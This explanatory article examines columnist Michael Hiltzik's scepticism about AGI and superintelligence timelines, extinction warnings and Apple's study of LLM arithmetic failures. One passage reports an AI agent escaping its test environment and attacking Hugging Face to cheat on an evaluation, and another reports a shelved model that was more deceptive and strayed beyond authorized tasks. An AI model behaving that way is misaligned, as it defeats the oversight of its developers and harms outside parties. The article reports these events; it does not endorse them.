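# Michael Hiltzik's doubts about artificial general intelligence and the industry's timelines for superintelligence

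## Who is Michael Hiltzik, and which predictions does he dispute?

Michael Hiltzik is a business columnist at the Los Angeles Times. Since 2022 he has argued that forecasts of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, are sales talk with little science behind them. Most of the forecasters he disputes run companies that stand to gain if the public believes them, chiefly Elon Musk of Tesla and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Hiltzik approaches the subject as a reporter, interviewing researchers, reading their papers and comparing their findings with what the companies promised.

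Hiltzik joined the Los Angeles Times in 1981 as a financial writer and later reported for it from New York, Nairobi and Moscow. In 1999 he and his colleague Chuck Philips won the Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting for a series on corruption in the music industry. Several of his books deal with big technical projects and the money behind them. *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) is a history of Xerox PARC, the laboratory where much of personal computing began. *Iron Empires* (2020), about the railroad barons, covers an investment craze that came long before the AI boom.

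He also has a personal stake, which he discloses. Meta used some 200,000 books, including one of his, to train its LLaMA chatbot without paying the authors, according to a teaser for another of his columns that the Los Angeles Times ran inside Hiltzik's *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* (September 2024). An author in that position has a grievance against the industry and perhaps a financial claim on it. Readers may fairly keep this in mind when he writes about the companies' motives. It matters much less when he reports that a model got a sum wrong, since anyone can check that.

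### The terms

People disagree on how to define AGI and how to test for it. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) describes a system that "matches or surpasses human capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks", but people can interpret "virtually" differently. One person may count a system that does most office work as well as an ordinary employee, while another may require one that can make a first-rate scientific discovery unaided. Superintelligence is the step beyond AGI, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A timeline is a forecast of when either will arrive, and two people who agree about everything the machines will do can still give different timelines because they define the terms differently.

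Modern chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to make its answers useful. To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

Scaling means improving such models by giving them more computing power and data. Much of the disagreement over timelines is about how far scaling can go. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (September 2024) quotes Altman's view that "AI is going to get better with scale" and that the remaining problems will be solved. Hiltzik sides with the significant number of technical people who, according to Axios, thought OpenAI's approach would not be enough by itself and the field would need other kinds of machine learning.

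### The columns

His main columns on the subject, in order:

- October 2022: *The artificial intelligence field is infected with hype*, on Tesla's robot demonstration and how to read AI news.
- January 2023: a column on the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his fifth annual scorecard of technology predictions.
- Mid-2023: a column on the hype about chatbots.
- January 2024: *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, on Brooks's sixth scorecard.
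- September 2024: *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble*, on falling share prices and disappointed business users.
- November 2024: *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think*, on a study of LLMs and grade-school arithmetic.
- August 2025: a column on OpenAI's launch of its GPT-5 model.
- October 2025: *Musk and other tech gurus say human-like robots are the next big thing*, on humanoid robots.
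- January 2026: *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, on Brooks's eighth scorecard.
- October 2026: *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, on forecasts of human extinction.

Brooks is the main source in four of the ten. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and once directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. In January 2018 he published a set of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and he has publicly graded them every New Year since. Hiltzik and Brooks have very similar views on how fast technology advances.

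### The forecasts and Hiltzik's replies

Musk's best-known statement in these columns gives no date for the future it predicts. At Tesla's "AI Day" on September 30, 2022, he introduced a humanoid robot, Optimus, that could walk gingerly, wave its arms and hold a watering can over plant boxes. "This means a future of abundance," Musk told the audience. "A future where there is no poverty." He called it "a fundamental transformation of civilization as we know it". Hiltzik responded within weeks, granting that humanoid robots might one day bring about such a change but adding that "no one really knows when or if that utopia will arrive".

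Hiltzik returned to the same words three years later, after Musk predicted at a Tesla event in July 2025 that humanoid robots could eventually bring the company "$30 trillion in revenue". This time Hiltzik quoted Brooks, who said that believing any of this will happen "any time within decades is pure fantasy thinking". Tesla did not respond to Hiltzik's request for comment. Musk did not mention AGI in either statement, though a robot that ends poverty would presumably need something close to it.

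In 2015 Musk predicted that the first fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and that regulators would approve it by 2021. Hiltzik reported in January 2024 that Brooks had judged both predictions wrong. Self-driving cars matter to Hiltzik's case because Brooks likened the level of hubris about them in 2018 to that in 2023 about ChatGPT as a step towards AGI "just around the corner".

Altman has been more specific about superintelligence. In "The Intelligence Age", a September 2024 essay on his website, he suggested that it might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then would be in 2030, and four thousand would be in 2035. Hiltzik does not seem to have responded to this estimate. His column on the AI bubble had come out earlier that month. The Apple column, published in November, ran under a photograph of Altman with a caption about whether his products can really "think",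 but it covers what models could do at the time and does not address his timeline.

In another post, quoted in Jabberwocking's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He was "pretty confident" that everyone would see what the company saw "in the next few years". In June 2025, he published "The Gentle Singularity". The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in a 2005 book, where he predicted human-level AI at around 2029 and a merging of humans with computers at around 2045. Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, after which nobody could predict the course of technology. Altman described a much quieter change, in which each new ability soon becomes routine. The American Prospect (2025) summarized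 his claim as being that the process had already started.

By July 2026, Altman was no longer qualifying his claim about the singularity. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he told the *Relentless* podcast. "This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune report *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, discussed the remark alongside an incident from the previous week. An agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Musk, responding to a post about recent advances that included this one, wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity."

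Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. He argued that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez also pointed out that every new capability can count as further evidence for Altman's gradual version, so that version is very hard to refute, unlike a forecast of "a few thousand days."

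Hiltzik interprets the Hugging Face attack much as Jackson does. In October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI had deliberately disabled the safeguards that would have prevented it, so the people in charge were at fault. He was responding to forecasts by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Coxon, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had warned that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hiltzik replied, "No, AI is not poised to extinguish humankind." He cited Michael Vermeer of the Rand Corporation, who thinks such estimates are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts.

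This is the closest Hiltzik has come to disputing a dated prediction about very powerful AI, but it doesn't dispute a date for AGI. Someone could agree with the whole column and still expect AGI in 2028, because extinction requires both a capable machine and people losing control of it. According to Hiltzik, people can keep control if they make the effort.

The two most precise AGI forecasts of the autumn come from co-founders of Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in *"It's Soon"*, and said of his estimate, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." That means late 2028 or 2029. On November 25, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The two may not be forecasting the same thing, since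 Legg's "minimal" suggests a lower standard. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

Hiltzik does not appear to have answered either man, though Legg's estimate is only days old. He also does not seem to have replied to "The Gentle Singularity" or to Altman's podcast remark. He challenged Altman in August 2025, but over GPT-5, which Altman had likened to a "PhD-level expert". His direct replies therefore cover Musk's robots, the merits of GPT-5 and the extinction warnings. He has offered no specific rebuttal to most of the AGI and superintelligence dates that the heads of the leading laboratories have given since 2024.

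Hiltzik answers these timelines with a general objection that predates them. In October 2022 he wrote that AI hype typically draws "a straight line from an existing accomplishment to a limitless future", as if every obstacle would resolve itself. He quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying that the field had a number of obstacles to clear "and we don't know how". In January 2024 he repeated Brooks's advice to do good things with LLMs without believing that they put us "on the verge" of AGI. If the objection is sound, it applies to Hassabis and Legg as much as to anyone, but in making it Hiltzik does not explain what is wrong with their particular estimates or what evidence would make a short timeline reasonable.

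Hiltzik gives no timeline of his own. "No one knows where AI is heading," he wrote in 2022, and he has mostly kept to that view. The dates in his columns come from Brooks, including the prediction that no robot will seem "as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" before 2048. That date isn't directly comparable to Legg's 2028, because a system could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do at a desk without seeming as attentive or faithful as a dog.

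The boldest forecast published under Hiltzik's name is in the Apple column's headline, which says that AI bots can't think "and possibly never will". Editors often write headlines, and Hiltzik is more careful in the column itself. He ends it by quoting Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of how companies market AI, who says that the models' errors will persist "until we have some new technology".

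## Why does he call talk of AGI marketing rather than science?

Hiltzik bases his objection to the timelines on four claims, which he makes in columns from 2022 to 2026. He argues that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to test a machine for it, that people tend to imagine a mind behind fluent language, that the people announcing progress make money if the public believes them, and that those same people treat each success as a sign that human-level AI must follow soon. These claims are largely independent of one another.

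### Can anyone test for AGI?

In his August 2025 column on GPT-5, Hiltzik drew on *The AI Con*, a book published that year by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Bender and Hanna regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for technologies that have little in common. If researchers can't agree on what intelligence is, no one can check whether a company has kept its promise to build a general version of it.

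The companies themselves have supplied evidence for these critics' view. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed, for the purposes of their contract, to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. That standard is measurable, but it is commercial rather than scientific. In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term".

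Researchers have tried to define AGI more precisely. *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), grades systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper puts the general chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level, "emerging", roughly equal to an unskilled person. It does not list the tasks, though, and most of the disagreement would be about which ones to include.

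Shane Legg, one of Morris's co-authors, uses "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. In 2023 he outlined a demanding test to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Testers would first give the machine a wide range of tasks with known human scores. If it matched people on all of them, and determined testers still couldn't find an ordinary task on which it did worse than people, Legg would call it AGI.

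Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Definition of AGI* by scoring AI models against a well-educated adult. They used an established theory of human intelligence to divide the adult's abilities into ten areas, and weighted each area equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. Gary Marcus, whom Hiltzik quotes against the companies, is a co-author.

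A forecast tied to one of these definitions is testable because it can turn out to be wrong. Legg's forecast of a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 is testable in this way, even if people will quarrel over borderline results. The definitions don't settle whether a machine that passes would be intelligent in Bender and Hanna's sense. Tests designed for people may measure something else in a machine that has seen thousands of similar questions. But an employer who wants to know whether software will be able to do an office's work in 2028 doesn't need to know whether it is intelligent in that sense. So the objection is strong against Musk's "future of abundance" and Altman's singularity, but much weaker against Legg's forecast.

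### Imagining a mind

Hiltzik has repeatedly reported that people readily credit machines with thought when they show even slight human characteristics. His standard example, which he used again in October 2026, is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. In its best-known form, it played a psychotherapist. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it, swapped "my" for "your" and inserted the pieces into a stock reply. Someone who typed "I am unhappy" might get back a question about how long they had been unhappy. If the program found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on." Even people who knew they were talking to a machine thought it showed human emotion. Weizenbaum later recalled that his own secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

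Bender made a related point in Hiltzik's October 2022 column, where she warned of a "sleight of hand" that leads readers to treat something in the form of a human product as equivalent to that product. A program can produce what looks like a contract without having the facts needed to make it legally valid. Automatic essay graders can make the same mistake as readers. Les Perelman of MIT built a program called the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or Babel, and showed that the graders could not tell its pompous nonsense from cogent writing.

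ELIZA is good evidence that people's impressions of a chatbot are unreliable, but poor evidence about what a different program can do. Anyone can see how simple ELIZA is by reading its short script, whereas the only way to learn what an LLM can do is to give it tasks and check the results. When a checking program accepts an LLM's mathematical proof, that verdict doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the LLM.

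Hiltzik responds to such results by asking who deserves the credit. In the October 2026 column, he discussed OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A mathematician who had been working on the problem with the help of an OpenAI system essentially accused the company of plagiarism. OpenAI denied this but acknowledged that it "cannot rule out" that anonymized data from his group's use of its products helped improve its models. Hiltzik also described an objection by Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, to Anthropic's announcement that Claude had discovered a new enzyme. Rodríguez Mestre said his team had already found the pattern and had revealed it to Claude while using it as a tool. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system and that it had not trained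 Claude on user transcripts.

The complaints are serious if they are right, because the companies would have taken credit for other people's ideas, and outsiders would have less reason to think that the models can do research unaided. But both disputes are over where the ideas came from, not whether the solutions work. ELIZA's lesson, that fluent talk can fool people, doesn't help settle where the ideas came from.

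### Who profits from the claim?

Hiltzik relied on Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, for the commercial part of his case. On the day of Tesla's robot demonstration in 2022, they posted a checklist of 18 pitfalls in AI reporting. One is illustrating articles with humanoid robots, and Hiltzik admitted his own column carried such a picture. Another is describing software with verbs such as "learning" and "seeing". Kapoor pointed out that nobody says "the truck is driving on the road" as if no person were involved. The word "superhuman" is also a pitfall, because it "hides how mundane the tasks are". Readers should expect an article to be over-optimistic if it quotes only company spokespeople or the researchers who built the tool.

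Kapoor suspected that some researchers hide the human ingenuity behind their systems because the promise of an AI breakthrough attracts investors, much as the label "dot-com" did around 2000. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau (2001) found that shares of companies that added "dot-com" to their names beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, whether or not the business had much to do with the internet. The internet still went on to transform commerce, so it would have been badly wrong to conclude from those share prices that the technology was empty.

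A seller's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. AI companies had as much reason to boast about work that failed as about work that succeeded. Kapoor and Narayanan are suitably cautious in saying that an article with only company sources is "likely" to be too rosy. In fairness, the critics' claims need checking too, since Bender and Hanna have a book to sell and Hiltzik has a grievance over the use of his own.

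### The straight line

The straight line that Hiltzik complained of in 2022 often starts from a success that was smaller than it looked. A 2019 CNN article, for instance, reported that AI "may be as effective as medical specialists" at diagnosing disease. Kapoor noted that the success covered only a very narrow range of diseases, yet the article described the system as emulating human intelligence. Yann LeCun's technical reason for doubt was that, in 2022, nobody had a method for machines to learn how the world works, as babies and many young animals do.

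LeCun's objection is better than a general complaint about hype because he identifies a part that AI systems are missing. If he was right, progress towards human-level AI should stall until somebody finds it. He has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems that learn the way he had in mind. That makes him an interested party too by the standard in Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist, though it is no reason to think he's mistaken.

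The charge of drawing a straight line fits Musk, who went from a robot with a watering can to predicting the end of poverty. It fits some later forecasters less well, because they say what would drive the progress they expect. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing fears that the companies are close to "recursive self-improvement", the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor by itself. Some of the people it refers to think this could happen as soon as next summer. They may well be wrong, but they make a specific causal claim, and rebutting it means explaining where the process would fail.

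### The extinction warnings

By the autumn of 2026, the most alarming claims about AI were coming from people who built it. After warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, Hiltzik's newspaper ran a story on September 11 asking whether there was really a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone. Then a leaked copy of Anthropic's IPO prospectus mentioned "existential risks to humanity". Hiltzik wrote in October that it might be "time to get a grip".

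He thinks the warnings distract from harm the industry is already doing, such as the environmental damage from data centers and the loss of jobs. His emphasis on job losses is a change from 2022, when he quoted Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who argued that automation usually ends up increasing employment.

Vermeer, the Rand researcher whom Hiltzik cites against the extinction estimates, objects that they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, pointed out that even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave some 800,000 people alive. He and his Rand colleagues examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that to wipe out humanity, an AI system would have to have human extinction as its goal, gain control of key physical systems,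 persuade or deceive people into helping, and then keep running without anyone to maintain it. They still wrote that the threat "cannot be ruled out". Hiltzik says they thought it probably should be, which is a stronger claim than the words he quotes.

This exercise is useful because it replaces a frightening number with a list of things that would have to happen. But a system much more capable than any person might find a route that the Rand researchers didn't think of, so a low estimate also depends on assumptions that nobody can test. Vermeer acknowledges that AI researchers say in surveys that they find extinction plausible, and that hundreds of them have signed a statement ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war.

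Hiltzik blames the panic partly on "a misused metaphor". He quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has followed the field for more than 40 years and objects to accounts of the Hugging Face attack in which rogue agents escape from their cages and scheme together. She blames the people who "failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Hiltzik adds that other hacks seem to have happened because managers left AI systems running unattended.

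He and Mitchell are surely right about blame, because a company can't excuse itself by pointing at its software. But that doesn't mean the danger is small. Hiltzik writes that the systems are "still under their handlers' control", and in the same sentence that the handlers have "taken their eyes off the ball". A capable system that nobody is watching is much of what the people issuing warnings fear. Coxon was also accusing people. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechSpot (2026). He and Hiltzik largely agree about who would be at fault, though they disagree about how bad the result could be.

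### Do the companies believe it?

Other critics have made the commercial argument about extinction more bluntly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing", since it came weeks before a share sale that could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* called extinction a story imposed by the industry. A writer in The New Republic described threats of superintelligence as "bizarro marketing", whatever the executives believe. Anthropic had just announced that it would share its Mythos model with only a few organizations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and telling such rich companies that a product is too dangerous for general release also advertises its power.

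Ball's version doesn't easily explain why so many outsiders share the fear. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal whose research helped found modern AI, has given such warnings for years, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another in May. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for related work, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Just after receiving a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), also a mathematician, explained that he had joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He says that he is no expert and that until recently climate change worried him more. Mathematical talent doesn't make anyone good at forecasting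 extinction, but none of these people appears to be trying to sell chatbots.

Some firm sceptics also think that the companies' staff mean what they say. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport wrote that the more he talked to sources connected to the companies, the more he blamed their futurist beliefs for much of their irresponsible behavior. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected Coxon's prediction but valued his posts as evidence of what people inside the companies think. Hiltzik mentions that Coxon spent only a few months at Anthropic, but Coxon had worked at OpenAI for three years before that. Hiltzik himself, in January 2026, attributed the hype to "promoters, marketers and true believers", and the last group can be wrong without selling anything.

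Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In a post quoted in a broadcast on TPT, a public television station, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in public "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he's right, they are playing the danger down, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of it were marketing. But he is only one witness, and outsiders can't check private conversations.

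The companies' behavior when safety costs them money is better evidence. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Giving up a planned release is an unlikely way to increase sales. Still, a company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same decision, because the Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, which customers don't want. OpenAI also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November.

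Advertising fear can also hurt AI companies. A March commentary in Fortune (2026) blamed Altman and other executives for the public's hostility to AI, saying they had overhyped the technology while alarming people about their livelihoods. The warnings also didn't bring Anthropic the $2 trillion valuation that Axios had mentioned. It went public in November at $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues, though AI shares had fallen sharply by then and nobody can say what the valuation would have been without the warnings.

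Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the hardest case for the marketing theory to explain because he has asked governments to restrict his own company. Franzen (2026) noted in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that, within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

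In a sceptical reply, *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argued that the American companies are really afraid of competition, and would love to stop fighting one another and be protected from China. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed Amodei's September call, as Doctorow might have expected. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain.

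Both motives could be at work, but the details of the rules matter more than why anyone supports them. Heavy paperwork for every developer would suit Anthropic, which can afford the lawyers. The waiting period would mostly slow companies that already have very strong models, including Anthropic, and would give smaller rivals time to catch up. Amodei's plan is aimed at the leading laboratories, and Sacks's charge would be more convincing if it also placed obligations on much smaller companies. Amodei does oppose a general pause, which would hurt Anthropic much more than a delay of two or three months.

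## Which failures does he cite as proof that AI cannot think, and do they still hold?

Hiltzik also argues that the products themselves can't think. His main evidence is in his November 2024 Los Angeles Times column, which opens with a math problem about kiwis. Oliver picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have? The small ones still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some AI models subtracted them and answered 185.

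### The Apple experiment

The problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), in which Apple researchers tested whether LLMs can really do grade-school mathematics. Developers often measure this with GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 word problems, but some of those problems may have ended up in the models' training data. The Apple team turned 100 of them into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers and rules for filling the blanks in. The rules often required the answer to be a whole number. The team filled in each template 50 ways to produce 5,000 new problems that needed the same steps as the originals.

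They also made harder versions. Some had one or two extra clauses that changed the calculation, such as a discount on phone bills over $10. Others had a clause that sounded relevant but made no difference, like the remark about the small kiwis. The team tested four models from OpenAI and 21 open models, which anyone can download, from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Meta. The table gives the scores of four of these 25 models, as the percentage of problems each got right.

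| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 83.7 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 89.7 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.2 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 94.9 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Phi-3-mini's score fell the most. OpenAI's o1-preview handled the irrelevant clauses best but still lost more than 17 points. The weakest model, Google's Gemma 2B, got only 12% of the original problems right, so its score of under 5% with irrelevant clauses is weak evidence of their effect.

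Hiltzik wrote that the models "consistently got it wrong". This is fair for the 21 open models, none of which got more than 30% of the irrelevant-clause problems right. But OpenAI's four models got between 54% and 77% right, so they were often but not consistently wrong. For the kiwi problem, the paper prints answers from only two models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, which both said 185. Hiltzik also wrote that all the models did worse as the problems became more complex, but o1-preview did about as well with two extra clauses as with none. He told readers who answered 190 that they had matched "the average grade school kid", but the Apple team reports no tests on children.

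### From 185 to "can't think"

Anyone who understands the kiwi problem can see that size doesn't matter, so a model that subtracts five seems not to understand it. The Apple team's explanation is that problems in the training data rarely contain useless information, and the models have learned to turn whatever they find into an operation. For example, they often multiplied when they saw the word "discount", regardless of context.

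Mehrdad Farajtabar, one of the team, wrote on X that the models "memorized what is out there on the web" and match new questions to it. He allowed that this was a weak type of reasoning, though not a genuine one by other definitions. The headline on Hiltzik's column, that the bots "can't think", leaves out that concession. Gary Marcus told Hiltzik that the models' ways of reasoning are "an approximation and not the real thing", and that "a calculator that's right only 85% of the time is garbage". Hiltzik also cited Melanie Mitchell, who tested GPT models on analogy puzzles in 2023. Young children can work out an abstract rule from a few examples, but she and her colleagues found "a large gap in basic abstract reasoning" between people and the best AI systems of the time.

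Rodney Brooks explained in Hiltzik's January 2026 column that an LLM doesn't answer a question directly but "gives something that sounds like an answer". Because it is trained to predict words rather than to learn facts about the world, it produces true and false sentences in the same way. Brooks doubts that more training necessarily helps, and would rather build models for particular fields and put guardrails around them.

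Brooks is right about how an LLM produces its output, but his description leaves open what the model has to compute to produce it. The most likely text after "44 + 58 + 88 =" is "190". When nobody has ever added a set of numbers in print, the most reliable way to predict the next word is to do the addition.

The errors show that many models were easy to mislead in 2024. They support the claim that AI "can't think, and possibly never will" only if the failure is inherent in LLMs, so that better training can't remove it. Farajtabar thought it was. He asked whether more data, bigger models or more computing power could fundamentally solve the problem, and answered, "We don't think so!"

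His team had some evidence for this. They gave models eight worked solutions to the same problem, differing only in the numbers and the irrelevant clause, and the stronger models did no better. Examples with their own irrelevant clauses didn't help either of the two models whose results the team describes. The researchers also trained Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on problems with one extra clause and found that it got worse at problems with two. But those clauses changed the calculation, so the experiment doesn't rule out training a model to ignore irrelevant ones. The table also gives some reason for optimism. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to work through a problem at length before answering, and it beat GPT-4o by 14 points on problems with irrelevant clauses.

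### Does better training help?

Other researchers have since tried training models on distracting material, and it works at least partly. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems with precisely controlled irrelevant information. This information hurt the models' performance, as it had in Apple's tests, but training on strong distractors improved their results, even on problems unlike those in the training set. *DAGGER* (2026) tested small models on math problems with distractors, which cut one ordinary model's score from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models built for reasoning did much better, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as much text.

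In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied why irrelevant clauses cause models to make mistakes. They wrote their own problems because Apple never released its set. On these problems, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 78.0% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and from 85.9% to 55.6% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. By tracking Llama's internal activity, they found that it solves a word problem in four stages: it strips away the story, plans which operations to use, puts in the numbers and then calculates. The irrelevant clause corrupts the planning stage.

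Qu and Gomes then tried to repair the damage without retraining the model. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, and they had identified 134 that work against using the irrelevant clause. When they doubled the strength of those heads, Llama solved 51% of the problems it had previously failed. Doubling the strength of a similar number of random heads elsewhere in the model fixed only 19%. They conclude that distraction corrupts one stage rather than causing "a global breakdown of reasoning". A critic could reply that a four-stage procedure learned from examples is still pattern matching, and perhaps it is, but it is very different from looking up the most similar problem on the web.

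*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) also repeated the milder part of Apple's experiment, in which only the names and numbers change. It retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in performance in only eight. The larger numbers in Apple's new problems accounted for the change in four of the eight. The paper's criticism doesn't apply to the kiwi result, because its tests left out the irrelevant clauses.

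Newer models have less trouble with the changed names and numbers. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model setups, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and found that these changes lowered scores by about 0.5 to 3.5 points. On a broader set of altered problems, some with irrelevant information, GPT-5 lost just under four points at its medium reasoning setting. It lost 7.6 points when the researchers also rewrote the stories around Apple's problems, but that figure probably overstates the weakness because they had thrown out many of the easier rewrites. None of these studies tried Apple's kind of irrelevant clause on the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show that the kiwi mistake has gone. But it has shrunk as training has improved, which is hard to explain if training can't fix the flaw.

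### Proofs and physics

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a "novel" goal, which rules out repeating a memorized solution. Proving something that nobody has proved before is about as novel as a goal can be. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is intractably hard. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

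*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that month that settles the problem. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude's counterexample proves that the answer is no, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

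Neither solution was on the web for a model to memorize. The models presumably combined techniques learned from other proofs, but mathematicians do that too. If this is pattern matching, pattern matching can solve problems that experts couldn't solve for decades, and the phrase no longer describes much of a limit. Brooks could fairly say that a proof checker is one of his guardrails, but a checker can only reject bad proofs, and the model still has to come up with a good one.

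In a broader test, *TheoPhysEval*, the physicists Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with access to the web, at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without it. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong because of subtle errors in the experts' own solutions.

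These problems apply known techniques to new cases, so they test originality less than the proofs do. Some of the mistakes are much like the kiwi mistake, though on far harder problems, because the model follows a familiar example instead of the question it was given. Claude Opus 5.5 once used the starting data from a published paper when the question specified different data. Two weaker models applied formulas for five dimensions to a problem in four.

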